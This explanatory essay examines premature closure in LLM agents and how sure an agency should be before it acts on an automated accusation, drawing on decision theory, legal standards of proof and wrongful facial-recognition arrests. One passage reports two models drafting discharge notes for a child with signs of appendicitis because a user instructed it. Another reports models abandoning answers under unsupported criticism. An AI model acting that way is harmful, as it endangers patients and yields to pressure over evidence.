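*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) provides evidence against an agency trusting a model's result because repeated runs on the same file give the same answer. The researchers built an agent on Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, and ran it ten times on each of 100 general-knowledge questions. At every step, the agent wrote a thought, searched for or retrieved a document, and read the result. After the fourth step, the researchers compared the ten runs' hidden states, which are lists of numbers the model computes internally. They used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. When the hidden states were more alike, the ten runs varied less in how many steps they took (a correlation of −0.35).

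Similar hidden states across runs indicate that the agent has settled into a stable way of handling a question. Much of the link between similar hidden states and similar behavior arises because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to be alike in both. The link disappeared once the researchers controlled for overlap in the retrieved text.

The similarity measure did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Similarity averaged 0.90 on questions the agent usually answered correctly, and 0.93 on 21 questions where it kept giving the same answer and was nearly always marked wrong. The agent scored ten out of ten on 64 questions and zero out of ten on 23. The second count is probably too high, because it appears to come from a rule that required the reference answer word for word. Under a more lenient rule, the standard agent was right 92% of the time, so it could have been wrong in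 every run on at most seven questions. Seven consistent errors in a hundred questions would still matter a great deal if each one were a false accusation.

Mehta and Datta also told the agent, after its first few steps, to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than when it received filler text of the same length, but they were no more accurate. An agency that chose a model for its consistency could likewise fail to notice that its decisions were no more accurate.

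Ten runs on Ruth's file use the same records and the same model, so a detail that misleads one run may mislead them all. If 5% of honest files contain a detail that misleads the model every time, all ten runs will report fraud in at least 5% of honest cases. Even if they also all report fraud in every fraudulent case, unanimity has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.05 = 20. At a base rate of 1%, this raises the probability of fraud to at most about 17%, and adding more runs does not raise that limit.

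Disagreement between runs is more useful than agreement. If four runs out of ten classify the payment as holiday pay, the evidence in the file does not settle the question. Mehta and Datta suggest sending unstable cases for more evidence or human review.

### Choosing tests that could refute the hypothesis

In the examples so far, the model mostly works with the evidence it already has, but an investigator also chooses what to look for next. Most of Wason's students mainly tried sets of numbers that fitted their guess, and the first rule they announced was wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted his task for eleven models, counting three Qwen models twice, with and without thinking mode. Each model started with three numbers that fitted several possible rules. For up to 45 turns, it alternated between guessing the hidden rule and proposing a new set of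 three, and received feedback on whether each set fitted the rule.

The researchers divided the number of proposed sets that violated the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. Under the ordinary prompt, this ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly tested sets that fitted its guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. But confirmation bias was not the only influence on success, since thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

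Two prompts originally developed for people helped on average. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick one property of its last set and propose a set with the opposite property, such as a descending set after an ascending one. "Dual-Goal" asks the model to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that conform and one for the sets that do not, which encourages it to explore both kinds. The paper reports that the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but its results for each model show that those averages fit only the six models in thinking mode. Across all eleven models, the average rose from about 32% to 39%. Among the five without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised it from 19% to 25%, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

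Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to train this habit into the models through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output. They trained Qwen models further on tests that the same models, or a larger one, had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, but left out the prompt. Models trained on their own prompted output did about as well without the prompt as they had with it. The smallest model nearly tripled its success rate when trained on the prompted output of a model four times its size.

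Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. When models had to work out which objects switched on a machine, the trained versions did better than the originals, but not as well as models given the prompt directly. The researchers also gave models hard mathematics problems, with up to five retries after a wrong answer. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% for the original. The 32B model's gains were small enough to be due to chance. In the mathematics test, the researchers told the model every time it was wrong, which an agency cannot do when it doesn't yet know whether Ruth is guilty.

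*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's original task with categories, partly because models' training data probably includes descriptions of that task. A player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and have to discover that the rule is "animals". If the player guesses "vertebrates" and proposes a dog, a trout and an eagle, the set fits the rule and doesn't refute the guess. Proposing three insects would refute it, because insects also fit the rule but aren't vertebrates.

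The researchers ran 100 such games on each of 12 models. GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of the reasoning models (those trained to reason at length before they answer), found the rule in 75% of games. The best ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. Size also mattered. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, found the rule in only 12% and 21% of games, fewer than any ordinary model. GPT-5.2-Chat predicted that its guess would hold in 27% of its tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the ordinary models. Even after allowing for differences between models, games with more of these confirming tests were much less likely to end in success.

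A confirming test isn't always a mistake. Bertolazzi and colleagues draw on 1987 work by the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who showed that the right test depends on how the hypothesis differs from the truth. Only cases outside a hypothesis can show that it is too narrow, as "vertebrates" is, and only cases inside it can show that it is too broad. Suppose an official believes that any payment from a former employer after dismissal must be wages for undeclared work. That belief is too broad, and the official can find the exception by looking closely at a payment that fits it, such as Ruth's. Phoning her employer is therefore a good test even if the official expects the employer to confirm the suspicion, because the employer could say otherwise.

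Players also lost games for other reasons. A player willing to drop its hypothesis still had to think of a better one, and players often drifted to hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the right category or began looking for patterns in the spelling of the words. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess about spelling or other surface features in 92% of the games it lost.

### Answering before the evidence arrives

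In real inquiries, evidence tends to arrive in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into fragments and revealing at most one per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. A later fragment adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

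In tests of 15 models, the average score was about 90% when models received the whole instruction at once and about 65% when it came in fragments. The researchers found that models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed solutions too early and then relied too heavily on them. Conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer early, compared with 64.4 when it did so late. Answering early may not account for the whole difference, since some kinds of problem may invite early answers and also be harder.

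Access to more information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that could retrieve documents while answering questions that required several facts. Retrieval improved their answers, but they still did worse when the question came in fragments, and performance fell most with the best retrieval method. An agent with access to payroll records could therefore still go wrong if it commits to a hypothesis before it sees the relevant record.

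Training can remove much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models that learned from their own output recovered 75% to 100% of the difference between the two formats, although the smallest model got worse at following instructions given all at once. Pointing out the mistake can also help. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback but could often fix an error once told where it was.

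Medical studies are closer to investigations because a doctor has to decide whether to stop or ask for more evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) revealed the evidence in each case step by step and let the model submit a diagnosis at any point. When a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too soon, the researchers showed it the evidence up to the point at which the case could be solved. The models then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. Where they did, they could use the missing evidence but had stopped before seeing it, which is premature closure in the strict sense.

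The order of the evidence also matters. In *CLIMB* (2026), simulated patients had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to identify the condition whose findings came first in the consultation, even though it had been instructed not to stop at one diagnosis. A benefits file that opens with an alleged overpayment might have a similar effect, but this experiment doesn't show how large it would be.

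In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five leading models multiple-choice medical questions with the correct option removed and allowed them to abstain. On average, the models still chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced this to 48%, but its effect varied widely between models. On questions from American licensing exams, the rate of wrong choices fell from 81% to 65% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 75% to 29% for Grok 3. The prompt also made Grok 3 less accurate on questions that did have a correct option, while the other four models lost about one percentage point of accuracy on average.

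These multiple-choice questions let the models decline to choose but not look for more evidence, so the same study's open-ended questions are more relevant. When patients left out information that a doctor would need but mentioned nothing alarming, the models gave a specific answer too soon in 73% to 96% of cases. When there were signs of an emergency, they did so in 5% to 36%. The models apparently detected danger more readily than missing information. A mismatch between two wage records contains no obvious sign of danger, so if the pattern holds outside medicine, a model might not ask for more information in such a case.

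Sometimes the user supplies the conclusion. One query described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and included an instruction to write notes for sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the instruction, even in some responses that named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. An official who asks a model to draft Ruth's fraud notice, without asking whether there should be one, also supplies the conclusion.

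### Models that change their minds too easily

Other studies find the opposite fault, in which models abandon promising approaches too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls this underthinking. It examined reasoning models that work through mathematics problems at length, often switching approach with a word such as "alternatively". One solution contained 25 separate lines of thought. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found hasty switching more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. *SteadyThought* (2026) reports that models often find an approach early on that would lead to the right answer, then keep switching anyway. It proposes training them to persist.

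A model that misjudges how promising its ideas are can abandon a good one too soon and keep a bad one too long. Harder problems also cause more switching between ideas, so difficulty may partly explain the link between switching and wrong answers. Still, these results suggest that training a model simply to doubt itself is risky, because a model that drops every suspicion at the first complication will miss real fraud.

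Models can also react too strongly to criticism. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) tested models that chose an answer, received advice from another model and then chose again. The models favoured their first choice when they could see it. When the researchers hid that choice and the advice contradicted it, the models changed their answer in up to 85% of cases. They also gave opposing advice more weight than supporting advice. A model that assesses Ruth's claim might therefore defend its own accusation while that accusation is visible, but give way too easily to a confident denial, even one without evidence.

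Models can recover from a poor first request for information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) examined runs in which a model's first request missed the information it needed and its second request found it. On one gene regulation task, these runs ended within 10 percentage points of runs that succeeded at the first request, for every model. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found that its 32 models usually identified the right category of disease but stopped there, and did not revise the diagnosis when later tests called for a more specific one. An investigator would make a similar mistake by correctly establishing that Ruth was overpaid but not finding out whether she had meant to deceive anyone.

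Newer and larger models often do better, as GPT-5.2-Chat did in the category game, but the improvement is uneven. GPT-5.6, which is newer still, favoured whichever condition came first in the medical consultations.

### From puzzles to investigations

Most of these experiments used puzzles, trivia or medical cases. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes several risks in police work, including that a model's summary could differ in emphasis depending on a person's gender or repeat victim-blaming language from an officer's statement. A slanted summary at the top of a file could become the early hypothesis for the next model that reads it. This is a reasonable concern, but finding out how often it happens and whether it changes the outcome would take an experiment on case files.

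Puzzles are useful for showing that a weakness exists and isolating its cause, because the researcher knows the answer and can vary one thing at a time. The number and category games show that many models tend to choose tests their hypothesis will pass, and that changing the prompt can alter this tendency. An agency cannot use these results to estimate how many honest people a model would accuse. The error rates are high partly by design, because researchers chose the trick questions to mislead and built the category games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow.

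The games are also more forgiving than investigations. In the number game, a model succeeded if any of its guesses was right, but an investigation that accused 44 people before finding the fraudster would not be a success. Some experiments may understate the problem. Laban and colleagues think real conversations are probably harder than theirs, because their simulated users always supplied everything the model needed by the end, whereas a real claimant may have lost a payslip the model needs.

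A more direct test would use closed benefit cases where later evidence established what happened. Researchers could put the automated flag at the start of one copy of each file and at the end of another, then let the model either request more records or recommend a decision. They could count how often the order changed the recommendation, how often the model stopped before requesting a record that would have cleared the claimant, and how often it stopped treating the claim as suspect after reading such a record. The sample would need to include real frauds, because otherwise a model that cleared every claimant would get a perfect score.

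## How sure a decision-maker should be before it acts

The police need stronger evidence before an arrest than a benefits agency needs before sending a letter, because an unnecessary arrest may lose an innocent person her job, while an unnecessary letter worries her and takes up some of her time. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can be used to work out how much stronger the evidence should be.

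### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Let p be the probability that a suspect is guilty. Acting against her is a mistake if she is innocent, which has a probability of 1 − p, and doing nothing is a mistake if she is guilty. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has the lower expected cost (the average over many such cases) when

(1 − p) × C(false positive) < p × C(false negative)

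where C(false positive) is the harm of acting against an innocent person and C(false negative) is the harm of leaving a guilty one alone. Rearranging gives

p > C(false positive) / (C(false positive) + C(false negative))

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold, the level of proof that an action requires. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the decision-maker doesn't have to assign a value to a wrongful arrest on its own, only judge how many missed offenders would be as bad as one wrongful arrest.

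Suppose a letter asking Ruth, the invented benefit claimant, about her March payment does 1 unit of harm if she is innocent, and failing to send it does 4 units if she is committing fraud, because the payments continue. The agency should then write to her only if the probability of fraud is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. The flag on her claim made fraud about 15% likely, so the expected harm is 0.85 from writing and 0.60 from not writing. The agency should first do a quick check, such as looking for a namesake. If that raises the probability to 30%, the expected harms become 0.70 and 1.20, and the agency should send the letter. The agency could also write a gentler letter. If that letter did half as much harm, the threshold would fall to 11%, and the flag alone would be enough to justify sending it.

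Suppose the police must decide whether to detain a suspect, and detaining an innocent person is ten times as bad as releasing a guilty one. They should detain the suspect only if the probability of guilt is above 10 / (10 + 1), or about 0.91. If they are 80% sure, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for detention and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for release, so they should release them even though the suspect is probably guilty.

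The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, lecture notes on his article, gives the same threshold in different symbols, P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility (badness) of acquitting a guilty person and Di is that of convicting an innocent one.

The ratio of 10 to 1 comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, treats it as a ratio of losses and also gets 10/11. Other writers have preferred ratios from 1 to 1,000, according to a survey cited by Nicita and Rizzolli (2014) in *In dubio pro reo*. These ratios correspond to thresholds from 0.50 to 0.999.

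A threshold of 10/11 doesn't mean that ten guilty people will escape for each innocent person who suffers. If the police have 1,000 suspects who are each 92% likely to be guilty, they should detain every suspect under this rule. About 80 innocent people will go to jail, and no guilty person will escape.

### Who decides what the errors cost?

Kaplan's formula leaves out any difference in value between correct decisions. Günther starts from a fuller version that covers all four outcomes, then sets the loss from both correct ones to zero, on the grounds that a correct verdict gives defendants what they deserve. If detaining a guilty person instead carries a loss of 0.5 units, from the court time and jail places it uses, the detention threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.95.

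Günther also suggests deriving the cost ratio from the punishment. If every three years in prison count as one unit, a 30-year sentence for murder gives a ratio of 10. The Dutch maximum for shoplifting, which he puts at four years and a €27,500 fine, gives a ratio of about 1.35 and a threshold of about 0.57. He offers these numbers only as a proof of concept, and the shoplifting threshold is hard to accept because it would let a court convict someone despite a chance of about 43% that they were innocent.

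In his calculation, the harm of a wrongful conviction grows with the sentence, while the harm of a wrongful acquittal stays constant. But freeing a murderer is presumably worse than freeing a shoplifter. If both harms grow at the same rate, the threshold doesn't change.

Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, found that even legal scholars disagree about how to value the four outcomes and which equations to use. According to *Decision theory reasonable doubt and utility erroneous acquittals*, the number jurors attach to reasonable doubt also varies considerably, depending on whether researchers ask them how certain they need to be or how they value each outcome. The study attributes this to confusion about which error is worse.

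The formula can show what an existing practice implies, though it can't settle these disagreements. An agency that issues fraud notices whenever fraud is more likely than not is treating a false accusation as no worse than a missed fraud, even if nobody there would defend that view.

### The legal standards

American courts use five main standards of proof, which become stricter as the consequences become more serious.

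| Standard | What it requires | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Less than probable cause | Brief detentions and pat-down searches |
| Probable cause | A reasonable ground for believing that this particular person is guilty | Arrests and warrants |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Ordinary civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Substantially more than a preponderance | Civil cases with more at stake, such as fraud findings or removal of citizenship |
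| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt about guilt | Criminal convictions |

Preponderance is the only standard of proof that translates easily into a number. Requiring a probability above 0.5 minimises expected loss if the two kinds of error are equally bad, which is often a fair assumption when two people dispute who should pay for an accident. According to the MIT notes, the harm in such a case has already happened, so a court that refuses compensation leaves the injured person to bear it. A criminal court, by contrast, can decline to punish anyone. *Burden of Proof*, an article by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, observes that scholars have given surprisingly little attention to why the standards are as strict as they are.

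The lower standards are harder to quantify. A guide by the Alameda County District Attorney's Office (2008) calls reasonable suspicion "merely probable cause lite" and lists several ways in which courts have avoided defining either standard. The US Supreme Court avoided defining probable cause in *Maryland v. Pringle* (Rehnquist, 2003). Police had stopped a car with three men in it, found $763 and five bags of cocaine, and arrested all three because none would say whose the money and drugs were. Rehnquist wrote for a unanimous court that there was probable cause to arrest the front-seat passenger. He added that probable cause can't be expressed as a percentage, because it depends on all the circumstances of a case.

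If exactly one of the men had owned the cocaine and nothing distinguished them, the probability that any given man was guilty would have been one in three. The Court did not have to decide whether that was enough for an arrest, because it thought an officer could reasonably infer that any or all of them were involved. It did say that probable cause requires less proof than a conviction. A standard below the 0.91 of the detention example makes sense if an arrest lasts a few hours and someone promptly checks the evidence, but it is much harder to justify if an innocent person may spend months in jail before that check.

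Kaplan gave two reasons for not giving jurors a numerical threshold for conviction. An instruction to convict above a 0.995 probability of guilt would amount to telling them that they could convict one innocent person in 200, and the right threshold would vary with the crime and the defendant. A juror's estimate of 92% might also be little more than a guess, because a witness's nervousness or a half-remembered conversation has no measured error rate.

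This last reason is weaker when the evidence comes from a machine. Goldberg's *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry* notes that police increasingly replace their own observations with test results from drug-sniffing dogs, DNA matching or facial recognition. Researchers can measure how often such tests are wrong, and a court can ask for the results. Software that raises alerts also needs a numerical cut-off, whether or not a court approves of numbers. The researchers Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson warn in Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* that vendors or agencies often set this cut-off without the public knowing.

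### A confidence score is not a probability of guilt

In 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon in Fort Myers, Florida. According to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), a database had flagged him as a 93% match for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant 300 miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Dillon is now suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains that such a score measures how close two sets of numbers are, each computed from a photograph. A 93% score doesn't mean there is a 93% probability that the photographs show the same person.

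The probability that a match is right depends on how many faces the program searched. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes how an operator can raise or lower the minimum score for a match. Suppose one in a million pairs of different people reaches that minimum. A search of ten million innocent people will then produce about ten false matches. If the offender is also in the database and the program always finds him, only about one match in eleven is right. If he isn't in it, every match is wrong. Ten million is a realistic number, since according to the complaint Florida's shared police database held over 38.5 million images in 2022.

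Even a correct identification doesn't prove guilt. The person in the footage may have only walked past the crime, or paid with a cheque he didn't know was forged.

A fraud score can overstate the probability of fraud when fraud is rarer among the people being screened than in the files used to calibrate the score. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the cases that score 0.9 turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose developers calibrate a program on old files, half of them fraudulent. A score of 0.9 then means that the evidence has raised the odds of fraud from 1:1 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the agency then uses the program to screen all its claimants, of whom 1% are committing fraud, the same evidence still produces a score of 0.9 but raises the odds only from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%.

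A language model's statement that it is "95% confident" may be even less reliable, because it need not be based on any count of past cases. In the calibration experiment described earlier, the small model's confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

Professional guidance is to treat a facial recognition match as a lead. SWGDE's *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison*, a 2022 statement by an American working group on digital evidence, tells police to complete other investigative work before making an arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky considers an uncorroborated match insufficient grounds for arrest.

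### Wald's rule for when to stop

A threshold for action doesn't tell an investigator whether to keep looking. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for stopping, known as the sequential probability ratio test, while working on the inspection of military supplies. An inspector could stop testing a batch of shells as soon as the results were clear enough, without completing a fixed number of tests. Applied to an accusation, the rule works as follows:

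1. Choose two tolerable error rates: α, the chance of accusing an innocent person, and β, the chance of clearing a guilty one.
2. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1. After each new item of evidence, multiply the total by that item's likelihood ratio.
3. Stop and accept the hypothesis of guilt if the total reaches (1 − β) / α. Stop and reject it if the total falls to β / (1 − α). Otherwise, get another item.

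With α at 1% and β at 10%, the upper limit is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 and the lower limit is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10. Suppose each item that points towards guilt has a likelihood ratio of 3. An investigator needs five of them, because four multiply to only 81 and a fifth brings the product to 243. If each item instead points towards innocence, with a ratio of 1/3, three are enough to clear the suspect.

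The items must be independent, meaning that if the agency already knew whether the suspect was guilty, one item would not help it predict another. Five printouts of the same payroll entry count as one item. If the agency multiplied their ratios anyway, it would pass the limit with evidence whose actual ratio is only 3.

Wald's rule limits premature closure because the investigator commits in advance to continuing until the evidence is strong enough. It also limits endless inquiry because, when the pieces of evidence are independent and of the same kind, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

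Reaching the upper limit, a likelihood ratio of 90, multiplies the prior odds of guilt by 90, so the probability of guilt also depends on how common fraud is. If 1% of claimants commit fraud, the odds rise from 1:99 to 90:99, and the probability of fraud is only about 48%. An agency can therefore keep both error rates where it set them and still accuse more innocent people than guilty ones.

To correct for this, the agency can calculate the limit from the probability it needs before acting. It divides the odds at that probability by the odds before any evidence. The table shows the results for a base rate of 1%.

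| Action | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Independent items of ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry letter | 0.20 | 25 | 3 |
| Civil finding on a preponderance | 0.50 | 99 | 5 |
| Detention | 0.91 | 990 | 7 |

Günther interprets the presumption of innocence as an initial probability of guilt equal to 1 minus the threshold for conviction. With a threshold of 0.9, the judge starts at 0.1, and the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 81 to convict. He avoids real base rates partly because judges who compare the defendant with different groups would start from different probabilities, and small differences can decide a case. In his example, the same evidence gives a final probability of 0.91 if the judge starts at 0.13, but only 0.84 if the judge starts at 0.12.

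That is a good reason for caution in a courtroom, where nobody agrees on which group a defendant belongs to. An agency that screens all its claimants has less excuse, since it can investigate a random sample and estimate how common fraud is. If 1% of claimants commit fraud, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 raises the probability of fraud to only 45%, below the 90% that Günther's rule is supposed to ensure.

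### Is one more check worth the delay?

Wald's rule counts items of evidence as if they all took the same effort, but one check might be a phone call and another a six-month audit. An investigator can weigh a check against the delay it would cause by estimating how often its result would change the decision.

Take the detention example again, with a loss of 10 for detaining an innocent suspect and 1 for releasing a guilty one, and suppose the police are 95% sure the suspect is guilty. That is above the threshold of 0.91, so if they have to decide now, they should detain him, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. But they could first ask his employer whether he was at work. Suppose this check clears 80% of innocent suspects and mistakenly clears 5% of guilty ones.

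If the employer clears him, the probability of guilt falls to about 54%, and the police should let him go. If not, it rises to about 99%. With the check, the police still detain an innocent person 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.20), which gives an expected harm of 0.10 units. They release a guilty person 4.75% of the time (0.95 × 0.05), which adds about 0.05. The total is about 0.15, so the check reduces expected harm by about 0.35 units. The check is worth making unless the call and the wait would together do more than about a third as much harm as releasing a guilty person.

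If the police were already 99.9% sure, the same check would be worthless. Even if the employer cleared the suspect, the probability of guilt would stay above 98%, and the police would still detain him.

In Dillon's case, waiting another day would probably have done little harm. The incident happened in November 2023, and the officer applied for the arrest warrant at the end of July 2024. The complaint alleges that the suspect was reportedly a regular customer, that a search of licence-plate cameras had suggested Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident, and that the officer left both facts out of his application. If the allegations are right, the officer already had some of the evidence that should have made him less sure that Dillon was the suspect.

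Delay is riskier when a suspect may cause more harm. A temporary measure, such as the one-hour hold on a bank transfer mentioned earlier, can prevent that harm while the check continues, and it needs much less evidence than closing the account.

### Should an automated accuser face a higher threshold?

The argument that machines should have to be surer than people before they accuse anyone runs as follows:

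1. The worse a false accusation is compared with a missed offence, the higher the threshold should be.
2. An automated system repeats its mistakes across many people.
3. People whom a machine accuses often have little chance to reply.
4. Some of the harm is irreversible.
5. A false accusation by a machine is therefore worse than one by a person, so machines should face a higher threshold.

The opening premise follows from the cost formula. The claim about repetition is true of many systems but doesn't support the conclusion without a further step. A thousand false accusations do a thousand times as much harm as one, and the same is true of missed frauds, so the ratio between the two harms stays the same and the threshold doesn't change.

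Making a decision many times calls for a higher threshold only if harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. This can happen when thousands of people appeal at once and each waits months for an answer, or when repeated searches turn up the same lookalike. Otherwise, it is better to guard against repeated error by testing the program on a sample of cases before using it on everyone, because a higher threshold gives little protection against a fault that makes the program assign innocent people a 99% probability of guilt.

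Human officials can also repeat a mistake by following a bad policy. In 2023 a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. The software reportedly rated the match "100 percent" certain, though Killinger carried several identity documents in a different name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer said he had made possibly hundreds of such arrests, and the lawsuit alleges thousands across the department.

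The chance to reply matters because the accused often has the best evidence of innocence. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota. "No one interviewed me," she wrote. Prosecutors dismissed the charges more than five months later. Her lawsuit alleges that detectives in Fargo relied on an uncorroborated facial recognition match and never looked at travel or financial records that placed her in Tennessee.

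Yet police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Both cities used the same software, so Lipps's long wait depended on what the detectives did with the match. The threshold for acting on a machine's accusation should be higher where nobody will hear the accused person's reply, but a prompt hearing can remove that reason for raising it. Suppose a wrongful fraud notice is three times as bad as a missed fraud when Ruth can phone someone who can cancel it. The threshold for sending the notice is then 0.75. If nobody can explain the notice and it takes a year to cancel, the ratio might be nine, and the threshold would be 0.90.

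The harm from a wrongful arrest can be irreversible. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, suspected Jalil Richardson of selling a stolen car after facial recognition software rated him an 85% match, although he lived 400 miles away and time cards showed he had been at work. He spent 86 days in custody. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), Richardson says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children as a result. The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor. Lipps left jail to find she had lost her home, her car and her belongings, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. A neighbour's mistaken tip could have led to the same losses, so the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to require more certainty before any arrest, whether a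 person or software first named the suspect.

The argument therefore supports a higher threshold only for some automated systems, mainly those whose mistakes are slow to be discovered and hard to challenge. Even where the threshold should be the same, a machine's flag may need more supporting evidence to reach it, because people can easily mistake its score for a probability.

#### What if machines make fewer mistakes?

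A stricter rule for machines could harm innocent people if it results in their cases going to less accurate officials. Suppose an agency's staff wrongly accuse 1% of honest claimants, a program wrongly accuses 0.3%, and both catch the same share of fraud. Among 10,000 honest claimants, switching from the program to the staff would add 70 false accusations.

Whether a program is more accurate than a person depends on the task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 for modern facial recognition in controlled settings such as passport checks, but much lower accuracy on surveillance images. People are not reliable on those images either. The ACLU's complaint cites average error rates of about 30% for professional facial examiners on simulated tasks.

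If a program rarely flags innocent people, its flags have a high likelihood ratio and need less additional evidence to reach the ordinary threshold. A more accurate program therefore doesn't need a lower threshold.

*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) argues that facial recognition alone does not cause wrongful arrests. In the at least seven cases then known, investigators had often failed to check alibis or collect key evidence. This suggests that an agency should measure the mistakes of its software and staff together. The ACLU has since counted at least 15 such arrests in the United States. Without knowing how many searches police ran, nobody can turn that count into an error rate or compare it with arrests that began with a human witness.

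#### Delay has victims too

Some police agencies argue that acting on an imperfect signal is better than missing a serious danger, according to Lungu and Johnson. The formula accounts for this, since the threshold for acting falls to 1% if a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Some responses to an alarm need stronger evidence than raising the alarm does. Lungu and Johnson compare policing with medicine, where a test for an infectious disease may allow many false positives so that it misses few contagious people, and professionals then examine the individual cases. In October 2025, a surveillance camera outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a bag of crisps in 17-year-old Taki Allen's pocket as a gun. Police arrived with weapons drawn, forced him to his knees and handcuffed him. A 1% chance of a gun at a school is more than enough reason for someone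 to look at the camera image immediately, which takes only seconds. Pointing guns at a teenager needs much stronger evidence because it could itself end in a death.

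## Why a high probability may still be too little evidence

Under the cost formula, an agency may act against someone once the probability of guilt passes the threshold, whatever kind of evidence produced that probability. Two imaginary cases have led many lawyers and philosophers to doubt this.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid to get in. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. If they sue a spectator at random, the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%. A civil court needs only to find the claim more likely than not, so by that standard the organisers should win. They could then sue the other 999 on the same evidence and collect from everyone, including the 499 who paid.

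The probability is much higher in a hypothetical case devised by the law professor Charles Nesson. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. One prisoner takes no part, and nobody knows which. Each prisoner has a 0.99 probability of being guilty, above the 0.91 threshold in the detention example, yet most people are unwilling to convict any of them on that figure alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of the debate, calls figures like these naked statistical evidence.

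A risk score raises the same question. Suppose an agency investigates a large random sample of its claimants and finds that 95% of those with a certain combination of age, postcode and occupation committed fraud. Tom, a hypothetical claimant, fits this profile, but nobody has looked at his claim. May the agency fine him? The 95% is a frequency measured among the agency's own claimants, so it is much better evidence than a raw confidence score. If the agency fines 1,000 people like Tom, about 950 of them will have committed fraud.

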